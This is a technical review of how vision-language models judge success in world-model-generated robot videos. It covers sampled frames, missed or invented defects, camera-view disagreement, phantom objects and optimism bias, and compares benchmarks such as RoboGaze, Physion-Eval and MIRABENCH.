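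The number of sampled frames also affects how strict a judge is in practice. Suppose 60% of a policy's rollouts show success, and every rollout has 93 frames and one harmless three-frame flicker. A judge that rejects any video where it sees flicker would report a success rate of 42% with 10 sampled frames, 31% with 16 and zero with 32. A judge that ignores harmless flicker would report 60% each time. Success rates from a strict judge are therefore comparable only if it saw the same number of frames from rollouts of the same length.

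### Glitches in skipped frames and after completion

Tseng and colleagues show one example each of two errors by their Gemini 2.5 Pro judge but do not report how common they are. In the first, the world model hallucinates between two sampled frames, and the judge labels the rollout a success. In the second, the hallucination appears after the robot has finished, but the judge counts it despite the instruction to ignore everything after completion. The second error would usually turn a success into a failure under criteria that fail a video for blur or a vanished object.

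Adding frames helps with the first error but could make the second worse, because many of the added frames may come after the task is complete. An expert demonstration of Lift takes 45 steps, while the policy rollouts in the training data last 400. If a test rollout also lasts 400 steps and the policy is as fast as the expert, 14 of 16 evenly spaced frames come after the robot has lifted the cube. The world model's errors have also had the most time to accumulate in those frames.

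A script could cut the video at the moment of completion instead of relying on the judge to ignore the rest. To find that moment, it could use a tool like the one released with RoboJev, which scores successively longer portions of an attempt. But each portion adds another chance of a false positive, and the cut could also remove a real failure, such as a cup falling after the robot places it on the edge of a shelf. Chen's own rule is the opposite of Tseng and colleagues': the task must be complete at the end of the attempt, and a dropped object means failure. That rule works on recordings, but in a generated rollout, a late drop could be caused by either the policy or the world model.

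### Whether models notice defects

The judge may miss a defect even when it appears in the sampled frames. *Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models at five frames per second, using three tasks and a set of 1,350 general videos, both realistic and animated.

| Task | Best model | Human experts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a video is real or generated | 74.0% | 93.6% | About 50% |
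| Pick the more realistic of two generated videos | 53.1% | 86.4% | 50% |
| Select all the defects present from six options | 9.8% | 80.3% | Under 2%, if only the exact set counts |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the first task and tied for highest on the third. VideoVeritas, a model trained to detect generated video, scored highest on the second.

Many of the weaker models may have barely checked for defects. On the hardest level of the first task, seven of the 19 models scored exactly 35.6%, and their scores on the other two levels were within three points of each other. Giving the same answer, probably "real", to nearly every video would produce this pattern.

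Tang and colleagues show one missed defect that is visible in a single frame and one that is visible only across frames, but they don't report separate scores for the two kinds. In the first video, a paddle passes through the hull of a boat in a small part of the picture. In the second, two footballs merge into one and then become two again. They attribute misses of the second kind partly to sparse sampling. A model that samples five frames per second would miss half of all glitches that last a tenth of a second.

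*GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for separate cues. People judged 400 convincing generated videos on 15 aspects of authenticity, and 11 models answered the same questions from eight frames per video. The table gives F1 scores for finding the defects. Texture and edges are the closest match to blur, and consistency between frames is the closest match to flicker.

| Cue | Visible in | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
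|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | One frame | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Edges and contours | One frame | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Lighting and shadow | One frame | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Consistency between frames | Several frames | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Continuity of movement | Several frames | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Physical interaction | Several frames | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
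| Average of all nine single-frame cues | One frame | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Average of all six multi-frame cues | Several frames | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models are relatively good at perceptual cues such as texture and weak at temporal and causal ones. The averages support this only slightly. The highest score in the test, Gemini's 0.70, is for consistency between frames, and every model did badly on lighting, which is a single-frame cue.

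Differences in F1 between cues are also hard to interpret, because the score depends on how common each defect is. A model that reports a texture defect in every video would score 0.68 if about half the videos had one. A model that reports a lighting defect in every video would score about 0.10 if only one video in 20 had one. Comparing models on the same cue avoids this problem, and the two commercial models were far better than the small open ones at noticing inconsistency between frames.

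The small models hardly used the order of the frames. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the eight frames, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for consistency between frames went from 0.27 to 0.26, and InternVL3.5-8B's stayed at 0.07. Giving the models every frame had a larger effect, lowering Qwen's score to 0.07 and raising InternVL's to 0.17. So a judge given more frames may still miss a glitch that appears in them. The experiment didn't include GPT-5 or Gemini. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) found similar insensitivity in ordinary video questions. Randomly dropping or shuffling frames left Gemini 1.5's accuracy unchanged and shifted that of several open models by about three points or less, although Claude models lost more.

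Long lists of possible defects, like the failure criteria of Tseng and colleagues, may not help either. When Zou and colleagues asked about several cues in one prompt, the two small models gave the same answer to every question for more than 90% of the videos. In another test, models had to check all 15 cues before deciding whether a video was generated. With this checklist, Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled every video as generated, up from 49% of the generated videos and 9% of the real ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B shifted almost as far in the same direction, while LLaVA-OneVision answered "real" much more often. For the other four models, accuracy on real and on generated videos changed by ten points or less.

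Some models also report defects that aren't there. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Skyra* that Gemini 2.5 sometimes mistook natural motion blur and compression in real videos for signs of generation. A strict judge that makes this mistake could fail a generated video of a fast robot for blur that a camera would also have recorded.

These tests don't measure whether a judge can tell if a task was completed. A judge may overlook a flickering shadow and still give the right verdict, or notice the shadow and wrongly reject a success. The scores in *Artifact-Bench* and *GenVideoLens* matter most when the rule requires the judge to notice defects, as strict prompts do, or when a brief glitch voids the outcome. They aren't evidence that judges are equally poor at recognising success.

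### Tests that damage the video on purpose

A controlled test compares a model's answers on a clean clip and on the same clip with a known defect added. No published test of this kind seems to measure how blur or flicker changes a model's judgment of whether a robot succeeded, though some measure related effects.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, added noise to the input of robot reward models. These models saw two moments from the same attempt and had to say whether the later one was closer to the goal, so guessing is right half the time. The corrupted image was

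$$\tilde I=(1-\alpha)I+\alpha\epsilon$$

where $I$ is the original with brightness from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracy of the best model, Robo-Dopamine, fell from 0.83 on clean images to 0.81 at $\alpha=0.05$ and 0.75 at $\alpha=0.10$. The larger drop removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Another reward model, VLAC, went from 0.71 to 0.69 and 0.66. The loss was smaller on simulator images than on video of human hands, where Robo-Dopamine fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

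These models are fairly robust to mild noise, but this noise covers the whole picture evenly and leaves edges in place, whereas a world model's blur may be worst where the gripper meets the object. Judging progress is also a different task from judging success, which can depend on the last few millimetres.

In *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation*, Ziaeetabar (2026) tested blur and missing frames on videos of people handling objects. A fixed program detected and tracked the hands and objects, then applied rules to decide, for example, whether a hand was touching a cup. Ziaeetabar degraded the videos in six ways at five levels of severity. At the worst level, reliability averaged over all six fell from 0.96 to 0.70 for static spatial relations such as "above", from 0.95 to 0.49 for contact, and from 0.92 to 0.39 for events such as grasping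 and releasing.

Ziaeetabar's sensitivity score measures how fast a relation's reliability falls as blur or frame dropping gets worse. For contact, the score was 0.10 under blur and 0.08 under frame dropping. For two things moving together, it was 0.08 under blur and 0.14 under frame dropping. This is consistent with blur hiding contact and missing frames hiding motion. The size of the losses may not carry over to vision-language judges, which don't use explicit rules and may be able to infer a grasp from an object's later position.

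General vision-language models lose accuracy when images are blurred. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which uses exam-style questions about still images, zoom blur was among the most harmful of many corruptions. At high severity, it lowered the accuracy of InternVL3.5-14B, one of the lenient judges in *WFM-Eval*, by 9.6 points. But reading a blurred diagram is a different problem from deciding whether a gripper is holding a carrot, so this drop is weak evidence of how blur affects success verdicts.

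### An experiment on verdicts

An experimenter could measure the effect of these defects on recorded or simulated attempts with known outcomes, say 200 successes and 200 failures. They would make five copies of each clip, each with one defect: blur around the gripper, the same amount of blur in the background, a three-frame blackout or flicker at a sampled frame, the same glitch between sampled frames, or a glitch after completion. The judge would receive every version with the same prompt and frame count.

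Parts of this design already exist. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) briefly replaces a robot's camera image with black or noise at chosen phases of a task, but it tests the policy's behaviour, not a judge. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) edits images to add an obstruction or change the background while keeping the task outcome fixed. People would still need to check each damaged clip, because heavy blur can hide the outcome, and then neither success nor failure is a correct verdict.

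The experiment would mainly measure how often damage turns a correct "success" into "failure" and how often it turns a correct "failure" into "success". With 200 clips of each outcome, a rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four points. The judge should also see each clean clip twice, since some verdicts change between runs even when the clip is the same. The experimenter would also ask the judge, in a separate request, whether the video contains a defect. Comparing the two answers would show whether the judge gives wrong verdicts because it misses defects or because it notices them and draws the wrong conclusion.

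Artificial blur may not resemble a world model's blur. For a closer match, the experimenter could pass the recorded frames through the world model's own compression stage and decode them without predicting anything new. The clips would lose the detail that compression removes, but the objects would still move as they did in the recording. People would again have to confirm that the outcome was visible. If the detector's verdicts changed on these clips, the cause would be image quality, not a wrong prediction.

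## Objects that change, vanish or jump, and camera views that disagree

Some defects in generated video change the events it shows, whereas blur and flicker usually just make those events harder to see. If a cup in a robot's gripper disappears or turns into a bowl, sharper frames won't show whether the robot completed its task.

### Which way each defect pushes the verdict

Some defects create the object that the task needs. Tseng and colleagues saw an eggplant appear in the gripper, which pushes the verdict towards success and, they warn, could make the policy look better than it is.

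Other defects remove something the robot needs. When the square nut's handle vanishes, for example, the detector is more likely to judge the attempt a failure, however good the policy is.

The same kind of defect can help the policy in one task and hurt it in another. If a cup vanishes, "put the cup on the shelf" fails, but "clear the table" looks complete. A jump helps the policy if the object lands at its goal and hurts it otherwise.

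A less obvious defect is a scene that stops changing. When the gripper moves only slightly, Tseng and colleagues' world model often copies the previous frame. The policy then receives the same image and makes no progress, which makes a verdict of failure more likely. They saw this more often in Tool Hang, where inserting the hook requires very small movements.

In the failures that Jeon and colleagues examined, the scene was usually stable until the robot touched an object, which could then disintegrate or turn into an unrecognisable shape. The world model therefore often does worst at generating the part of the video that decides the outcome.

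### When two camera views disagree

In the third example from Tseng and colleagues, the gripper seems to be holding a can in the front view, but the can is missing from the gripper camera's view. Two recordings of a real scene can also seem to contradict each other, but one of the two impressions must then be wrong. The generated video has no real scene behind it, so there is no way to determine which view is right.

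With this defect, a judge that relies on the front view will return "success", while one that relies on the gripper's camera, or fails any video with conflicting views, will return "failure".

Suppose the front view shows the wrong result of a grasp 10% of the time and the wrist view 20% of the time, independently of each other.

| Rule for accepting a grasp | Real grasps accepted | Failed grasps accepted | Balanced accuracy |
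|---|---|---|---|
| Both views show it | 72% | 2% | 0.85 |
| Either view shows it | 98% | 28% | 0.85 |
| The front view shows it | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |

In this example, ignoring the worse view gives the highest balanced accuracy. That would fit Jeon and colleagues' finding that their policy rankings got worse when the judge could use the wrist camera to decide success. Requiring both views still makes sense if false positives are much worse than missed successes.

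Tseng and colleagues suggest that the views disagree because nothing in the training explicitly rewards consistency between them. *ViewDreamer* (2026) addresses this by running one pretrained video generator per camera and linking the generators through a shared internal representation. This makes the views more consistent, but the wrist view remains difficult because that camera moves quickly. *Mem-World* (2026) adds that the gripper often blocks the wrist camera's view of the object. When the object comes back into view, the world model needs a memory of what it looked like.

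The disagreement may also affect the policy before any judge sees the video. *LIBERO-VPro* fed robot policies outdated images from one camera while the other stayed current. The success rate of one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97% to 37% when the third-person images were outdated, and to 11% when the wrist images were. Five of the six policies were more sensitive to the wrist view, which is also the hardest view for world models to generate. If the wrist view shows an empty gripper, the policy may open the gripper and try again, and the rollout then fails even though the front view showed a good grasp.

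### Hidden or gone

When the gripper blocks the view of a carrot on a table, the judge can't tell from that frame whether the carrot still exists. In a recording, an object that disappears this way is nearly always just hidden. In a generated video, it may have vanished, so the judge has to check later frames. If the arm moves away and the carrot is still on the table, nothing was wrong. If the carrot is gone and nothing could have moved it, it has vanished.

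Yang and colleagues wrote a prompt for such cases that gives the judge two frames and asks it to compare only the visible parts of the main object. The judge then decides whether a change of angle, grip or occlusion could explain any difference. An earlier design left about 70% of cases without an answer, and the new prompt reduced that to under 5%. The additional answers may not be correct, however. For example, if both frames show only the tip of a carrot, the judge can't tell whether the rest has changed.

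*PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, tests whether models notice such events in clean, engine-rendered video. It contains 600 pairs of clips that are identical except for one impossible event, such as an object appearing, vanishing, changing shape or passing through another object. Another 100 clips test for false alarms by showing an object going behind something and reappearing normally. A model gets credit for finding an event only if it also identifies the right object and frames. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an F1 score of 60.1%.

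Poor image quality can't explain these errors. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, the models often described it as having left the scene, even if it was still or moving too slowly to have left. A model judging robot video could make the same mistake with a cup that vanishes near the edge of a wrist camera's view.

Reka also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't always read every frame of a video. When researchers printed a random number on each of 120 frames, the model read back 72% of the numbers from the video, but all of them when it received the frames as separate images. In another test, it sometimes missed a change of position if the object spent a long time in the first place and only a few frames in the second. An object that jumps to the goal just before the end of a rollout follows the same pattern.

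### Completions that the robot didn't cause

Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, use a world model to choose between a robot's possible actions in a simulated kitchen. The world model generates a video for each of up to ten action sequences, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges which one to carry out. The prompt warns the judge that the video may show the desired outcome even if the robot didn't cause it, and describes three patterns to reject:

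- The gripper only comes near the object, or touches it for an instant, but the object moves as if the robot had pushed it.
- The gripper lets go or pulls back, and the object continues to its goal alone.
- The scene changes abruptly, and the object is at its goal afterwards.

A video in which an object changes, vanishes or jumps can still end with the right final frame, so a judge that sees only that frame can't reject it. A judge that sees the whole video can also fail to reject it by basing its verdict on the ending and then generating an explanation that fits.

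For this reason, Alzayer and colleagues make the judge record the cause before the verdict. It fills in a form in a fixed order, starting with whether the robot caused the outcome and by what mechanism. The options for the mechanism include pushing, grasping, teleporting, vanishing, moving without a cause and passing through the gripper. The judge then gives its verdict, followed by whether the gripper touched the object and a score for physical realism.

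The order of cause and verdict matters because each part of a language model's answer depends on what the model has already written. Given a video $x$, the judge first draws the cause $c$ from $p(c\mid x)$ and then the verdict $v$ from $p(v\mid c,x)$. Once it has written "teleported" as the cause, its instructions allow only one verdict. If it wrote the verdict first, it would draw the cause from $p(c\mid v,x)$, and the most natural continuation after "success" is that the robot grasped the object.

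The order can't help if the judge gets the cause wrong. Judges in FailBench often missed empty grippers and slipped grasps even on recordings, so they may report a grasp where the fingers never closed on anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro can also reason before it fills in the form, so it may already have settled on a verdict. Alzayer and colleagues send the video at 15 frames per second so that the judge receives all 81 frames, but Reka's test suggests it may not read them all.

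The second pattern also needs rewriting for other tasks. The judge's prompt specifies that objects in this simulated environment have no momentum, and that the robot must be touching the object when the object reaches its goal. With a real robot, a cabinet door may swing shut after a push, and a dropped can lands in a bin after the gripper has let go. A judge that applied the rule literally would mark both as failures.

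No published result isolates the effect of this prompt. Alzayer and colleagues report that the robot succeeded more often when the judge chose from more candidates, so its choices were better than random. But they don't compare the prompt with one that omits the warnings or puts the verdict first. They also report a correlation of 0.982 between success rates in the world model and in the simulator. According to the main text, people scored those rollouts by hand, but the appendix describes automatic scoring, so the correlation may not involve the judge.

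### Counting phantom objects

Part of the problem is that models have trouble telling where objects are in images. In Reka's test of objects that move without a cause, Claude Opus 4.8's score more than doubled when the prompt included the object's position in each frame as text. A separate tracking model could supply these positions.

In *WFM-Eval*, Khose and colleagues measure object defects with a tracker, without asking a judge for an overall opinion. The vision-language model Molmo marks each object's position in every frame. A program then compares these positions with those in a recording of the same task and counts four kinds of event.

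| Event | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom appearance | The tracker finds an object that has no counterpart in the recording | 10 |
| Phantom disappearance | The tracker loses an object that is still present in the recording | 8 |
| Position jump | An object moves too far between two frames, with no matching motion in the recording | 5 |
| Position drift | An object is too far from its position in the recording | 3 |

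The overall severity score for a video with $M$ frames and $K$ tracked objects is

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all events}}{MK}\right)$$

Khose and colleagues chose the weights to reflect how much harm each event would do to a policy trained on the video, but they didn't measure that harm for each event separately.

Their main finding is that phantom objects distinguish good world models from bad ones better than the other defects do. On 92 clips of a humanoid robot, Cosmos-Predict2.5, a newer version of the Nvidia model that Tseng and colleagues adapted, produced 52% more phantom appearances per frame and object than its predecessor, although its objects drifted and jumped less. Appearances and disappearances together rose from about 11 to 21 per 100 frames. If both figures use the same averaging, disappearances must have risen by a larger percentage than appearances.

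The older model also did better when Khose and colleagues adapted both models into policies for controlling a simulated robot, succeeding in 95.5% of attempts compared with 86.7% for the newer one. This compares only two models, which may also differ in other ways. Although the older model had the best severity score on the humanoid clips, it had the worst of the five models tested on a second dataset, which showed two-armed robots in kitchens. A world model that produces few phantom objects in one setting may therefore not do so in another.

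These measures are useful for comparing world models but much less useful for assessing a single verdict. In a 93-frame video with four tracked objects, one eggplant appearing from nowhere in the gripper would add only 0.03 to the severity score, although it could decide the outcome. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, and reaching even 0.40 in such a video would take about 15 phantom appearances, some of which may be the tracker's own mistakes. The program filters its detections, but the filters could also hide a real defect. One requires an object to be present in three of five neighbouring frames, so a two-frame disappearance may go unnoticed. Another rejects implausibly fast motion, so it could discard a real jump.

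Like a judge that receives a reference video, the program also penalises a different path to the right place, which it counts as drift.

### Missed defects and false alarms

Zhang, Jing and colleagues measured how often models overlook defects that people can see. Their benchmark *Physion-Eval* (2026) contains 12,718 videos of general physical events and first-person kitchen scenes, made by five commercial and open generators. Trained annotators marked physical glitches in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. In a separate test, untrained viewers and ten models judged whether clips looked physically realistic. Some of the clips were real, and the others were generated and contained clear glitches.

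Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the stronger models, caught about 26% of the third-person clips with glitches and 10% of the first-person ones. A clip counted as caught if the model flagged any problem in it, even one that wasn't the actual glitch.

A model that calls everything unrealistic would have a perfect catch rate, so Zhang and colleagues subtract from each judge's catch rate the share of real clips that the judge calls unrealistic. On this measure, the untrained viewers scored 25 to 37 points on third-person clips, depending on the generator, and the best model scored 19. On first-person clips, the viewers scored 48 to 62 and the best model scored 10. Showing the models more frames or letting them reason longer made little difference.

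*RoboGaze* (2026) found the opposite problem in generated robot videos. Annotators labelled every visible failure in the benchmark's 914 clips, which came from five generators, using 30 types that cover object defects, unfinished tasks and image quality. They recorded 1,847 failures, including 98 objects that disappeared, 86 that teleported, 63 that appeared from nowhere, and 58 that moved with the robot without a visible grasp. They found no failures in 210 clips.

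Researchers prompted eight vision-language models to reason step by step and list the failures in each clip. On average, the models reported at least one failure in 83% of the 210 clips where annotators had seen none.

The RoboGaze system uses the same models but divides the work. It turns the instruction into subtasks and splits the video into matching segments. For each segment, it selects up to three of six specialists, which are prompts for detecting one group of failures each, such as problems with objects or with the robot's body. A critic then checks every reported failure against the frames and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another. With RoboGaze, the average share of clean clips that received an empty report rose to 85%.

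That increase comes from the whole system, but tests with one model, Gemma 4, show that the critic is essential.

| Method, using Gemma 4 | Clean clips with an empty report | Severe failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 11% | 68% |
| One prompt with all 30 types and examples of normal behaviour | 58% | 79% |
| RoboGaze without the critic | 21% | 94% |
| RoboGaze | 86% | 91% |

Without the critic, the specialists find slightly more of the severe failures but raise far more false alarms. One reason is that each clip goes through nine checks, with three specialists checking each of three segments. If each check had a 15% chance of a false alarm, only 23% of clean clips would pass all nine.

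The full system costs about $0.20 per clip with Gemma 4, compared with $0.04 for the step-by-step prompt, and takes two and a half minutes. At that rate, judging 10,000 training rollouts would cost $2,000. The system hasn't been tested on disagreement between cameras, because every clip in the benchmark has a single view.

### Why neither error rate predicts the verdict

The same model can miss real defects and report false ones. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemma 4 reported failures in 89% of the clean clips and still missed 32% of the severe failures. Both errors can also occur on a single video. In one *Physion-Eval* example, people noticed that a melting block of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed both defects and reported a shadow artifact that wasn't there.

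The two studies also ask the models different questions. *Physion-Eval* asks whether a clip looks realistic, and most models answer that it does. *RoboGaze* asks for a list of failures, which encourages the model to find some. The wording therefore affects which kind of error is more common, but in both studies the models struggle to tell real defects from normal events. People find some cases hard too, and the *RoboGaze* annotators agreed less often about physical plausibility than about whether the robot had followed its instructions.

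Success verdicts depend on how the judge uses the defects it reports. Suppose 100 rollouts show the goal being reached, but in 20 of them the object teleports there. One judge reports a defect in 25% of the teleport videos and 5% of the others. A second judge reports defects more often, in 90% of the teleport videos and 80% of the others.

| How the judge uses its defect reports | First judge accepts | Second judge accepts |
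|---|---|---|
| Rejects every video with a reported defect | 76 sound videos and 15 teleports | 16 sound videos and 2 teleports |
| Ignores defects if the goal is reached | All 100 | All 100 |

The correct number is 80. Under the first rule, the suspicious judge discards most of the good rollouts, and 11% of the rollouts it accepts are still teleports. Under the second rule, its ability to spot teleports has no effect on the verdicts.

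It also matters which defects the judge misses. A judge that misses half of all object disappearances may still get every verdict right if the missed objects are all in the background, but many of its verdicts will be wrong if it misses the disappearance of the object that the robot is supposed to move.

Some evidence suggests that noticing physical defects and judging task progress are separate skills. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, RoboGaze described failures of task progress almost as well as the annotators, with an F1 score of 76 compared with their 78. On physical plausibility, it scored 55 and the annotators scored 70. A judge could therefore be good at recognising unfinished tasks but still accept a finished one when the robot didn't cause the result.

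The closest experiment to a test of verdicts used another 240 generated videos, 49% of which people considered usable as demonstrations. Each method ranked the videos, and the researchers kept the top-ranked half. With Gemma 4, 80% of the videos selected using RoboGaze were usable, compared with 66% for the single prompt listing all 30 types. RoboGaze also had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than that prompt on the main benchmark, so reducing both seems to help. But the annotators judged whether a video would make a good demonstration, so they would reject a clip that clearly and correctly shows a robot failing.

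## Generated successes that would have been real failures

False predictions are clean videos of successes that would not have happened, so even a perfect judge of the video accepts them. How often they occur depends on the world model's optimism bias, its tendency to show real failures as successes.

### Inflated estimates from an automatic judge

Quevedo and colleagues compared the success rates that GPT-4o estimated from generated rollouts with those from a conventional simulator. The estimates were too high when a policy's actions were unlike those in the world model's training data, such as actions with added noise, and too low when they were similar.

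Unfamiliarity may not be the reason, because noise also makes a policy fail more often. Even if a judge's error rates stay constant, they can raise the estimates for weak policies and lower them for strong ones, as in the figures for Wu and Gao's GPT-5 judge.

This design also can't show whether the world model or the judge was wrong. GPT-4o accepted very few failures in recorded videos, which suggests the world model was wrong, but that check didn't cover generated frames. People have to label what the generated videos show to determine which one was wrong.

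### What people see in the videos

Li and colleagues did this for their world model, DreamTrue, and an earlier one, Ctrl-World. Four policies made a total of 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. Both world models then generated videos from the same starting images and actions. Annotators who didn't know which model had made each video judged whether it met the simulator's conditions for success, and the majority vote set the label.

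| World model | Real failures shown as successes | Real successes shown as successes | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 (18%) | 83 of 96 (86%) | 12.9 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 (8%) | 85 of 96 (89%) | 7.1 points |

The first column of results measures optimism bias directly, with 95% intervals of about 13% to 25% for Ctrl-World and 5% to 14% for DreamTrue.

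Average success rates hide many of these errors. DreamTrue showed the wrong outcome in 23 of the 240 videos, but its overall success rate was only 0.4 points too high, because the 11 real successes it showed as failures nearly cancelled out its 12 false successes.

Li and colleagues also fitted a line to the success rates for the 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting. For Ctrl-World, the line was

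$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the depicted one. For a policy that never succeeds, the line gives a depicted success rate of about 9%, half of the 18% in the table. If Ctrl-World turned failures into successes equally often everywhere, the line would start near 18%. The lower starting point suggests that hopeless attempts usually look like failures, and that more of the false successes come from policies that often succeed, whose failures are probably closer to success. But each of the 24 points represents only ten attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

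The annotators judged only whether the task succeeded, so some of the 26 false successes may show something impossible that a judge could use to reject the video. The number that show nothing impossible is therefore between zero and 26.

Removing visibly impossible events from a world model's videos doesn't necessarily make the outcomes correct. Li and colleagues trained DreamTrue with a reward model that penalises visible defects. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with a defect in the interaction between robot and object fell from 48% to 6%. A model that tends to show an object rising after a missed grasp can avoid the penalty in two ways. It can show the object staying on the table, which is correct, or it can move the gripper slightly so that the grasp looks real, which replaces an obvious error with a false success that has no visible defect.

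DreamTrue's gripper followed the commanded path about as closely after this training as before, which is evidence against large shifts of the second kind. A shift of a few pixels could still determine whether a grasp succeeds without changing the path-following score much. Li and colleagues warn that when the camera's view is blocked or limited, their method may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong. They don't report how often the model showed failures as successes before this training, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between DreamTrue and Ctrl-World comes from the training.

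Human raters found a much higher rate of false success in a smaller test on a real robot. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted Ctrl-World to their scene using only successful demonstrations of moving a cup. They then altered the actions from other successful demonstrations and ran the altered sequences on the robot to confirm that they failed. Three raters from outside the author team watched the videos the model generated from 15 of these failed sequences. By majority vote, they judged that eight of the 15 videos showed success.

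With so few videos, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The failures also differed in kind from those in the DreamTrue test. Each began as a successful attempt and went wrong because of one change, such as a weaker grip, while the RoboTwin policies could fail in any way. A world model's optimism bias therefore varies with the set of failures used to measure it.

The same study shows why human labels matter. Xu and colleagues also used an automatic measure, which counts a video as optimistic if its final image is closer to a recording of the success than to a recording of the failure. By that measure, 13 of the 15 videos were optimistic, compared with eight by human labels.

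### Learning from successes

The usual explanation for optimism bias is that robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. *BridgeV2W* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to estimate the success rates of three policies on four real tasks. The estimates correlated well with the real rates ($r = 0.84$) but were sometimes too high. Chen and colleagues suggest that a world model trained mainly on expert successes continues to generate success when the actions are slightly wrong, although the same errors can make a real robot fail. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* describes a similar "self-correcting" of failures.

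In *MIRABENCH*, Yang and colleagues express the idea as a product of two influences on the generated video $v$:

$$p(v\mid o_0,a)\propto p_{\text{prior}}(v\mid o_0)\;p_{\text{residual}}(v\mid o_0,a)$$

The first factor is what usually happens after a starting image $o_0$, and the second is what the actions $a$ add. Suppose 95% of the training videos that begin with a carrot beside a plate end in success, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. If the actions favour failure by 5 to 1, the combined odds are still 3.8 to 1 for success, so the model would generate a success 79% of the time. If the training data had equal numbers of successes and failures, the same actions would lead to a generated success only 17% of the time.

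To test for this bias, Yang and colleagues altered successful action sequences in six ways, including a weaker grip, an early release and a tilted wrist. They measured how often each world model's video reflected the change, a score they call failure preservation. Further training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot raised the two-billion-parameter DreamDojo model's completion rate on normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered its failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger, 14-billion-parameter version scored lower still, at 12.8% both before and after this training.

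This is what the explanation predicts, but the test has weaknesses. The percentages suggest about 39 test cases per model, so the drop from 48.7% to 23.1% is from 19 cases to nine. The scores also come from a vision-language model that compares late frames of the normal and altered videos. It counts a pair as optimistic if the object ends up in roughly the same place or state in both, even if both videos show the same failure. Such shared failures were probably common with the original two-billion-parameter model, which rarely completed the task even with normal actions, so the true increase in optimism could be larger than the scores suggest.

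More seriously, Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail and didn't execute them. Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration in the LIBERO simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded. Only 14% failed at a severity of 0.4 and 37% at 0.6, and *MIRABENCH* uses 0.5. The robots and tasks differ, so these rates don't carry over directly, but some of the predictions *MIRABENCH* counts as optimistic may have been correct.

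The *MIRABENCH* results from human labels don't resolve this. They depend on the same assumption, and the paper gives two different optimism rates for one of the four models, 35.7% in a table and 62.1% in the text.

### Which failures a world model needs to see

Xu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the training data but not the model's architecture or training objective. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration, alters the actions from some point onward, and executes the altered sequence. It then adds these attempts to the training data with their real outcomes, whether they failed or succeeded.

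On the real robot, 15 of 15 failures still looked like successes by the automatic measure after further training on successful demonstrations alone, compared with six of 15 after the same amount of training with CureWM. The human raters saw success in none of the 15 CureWM videos. Adding only the altered attempts that had succeeded left the automatic count at 15, so the improvement didn't come simply from more varied successes.

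Xu and colleagues' largest experiment used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value, which is a number meant to be higher when the task is more likely to succeed. They counted a prediction as optimistic if the value for a failed attempt was above 0.5. On 484 failures in LIBERO, 79.5% of predictions were optimistic after further training on the original data, compared with 30.2% after CureWM. In three more CureWM runs, the rate was 38% to 43%.

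The generated images improved much less than the values. On 231 of these failures, the share of final images closer to success than to failure fell only from 56% to 45%. For failures caused by a tilted wrist, optimism in the values fell from 94% to 24%, but optimism in the images fell only from 100% to 82%. A success detector receives the images, so the improvement in the values overstates how much this training would help it.

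The original LIBERO data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, so a complete lack of failures can't explain the bias. Repeating those 300 more often during training reduced optimism only to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues then compared two sources of new failures, using 140 from each and matching everything else as closely as possible. Adding failures from a policy's own attempts reduced optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, while adding failures made by altering demonstrations reduced it to 46.9%.

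They offer a mathematical reason why altered demonstrations could be more useful. Suppose the training data contain only one action sequence for each starting scene $x$, given by $a=\pi(x)$. For any model $f(x,a)$ that uses the actions, there is another model

$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

that ignores them and fits the training data equally well. Training therefore doesn't force the world model to learn what different actions would have done.

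That changes when the data contain a success and a failure from the same scene. A model that ignores the actions must give both the same probability of success $p$, so its loss on the pair is

$$-\log p-\log(1-p)\ \ge\ 2\log 2\approx 1.39$$

A model that uses the actions can bring this loss close to zero. The argument covers only what the data make possible, and a trained network may learn something different. Scenes also resemble one another, so a network can learn something about the effect of actions even without exact pairs.

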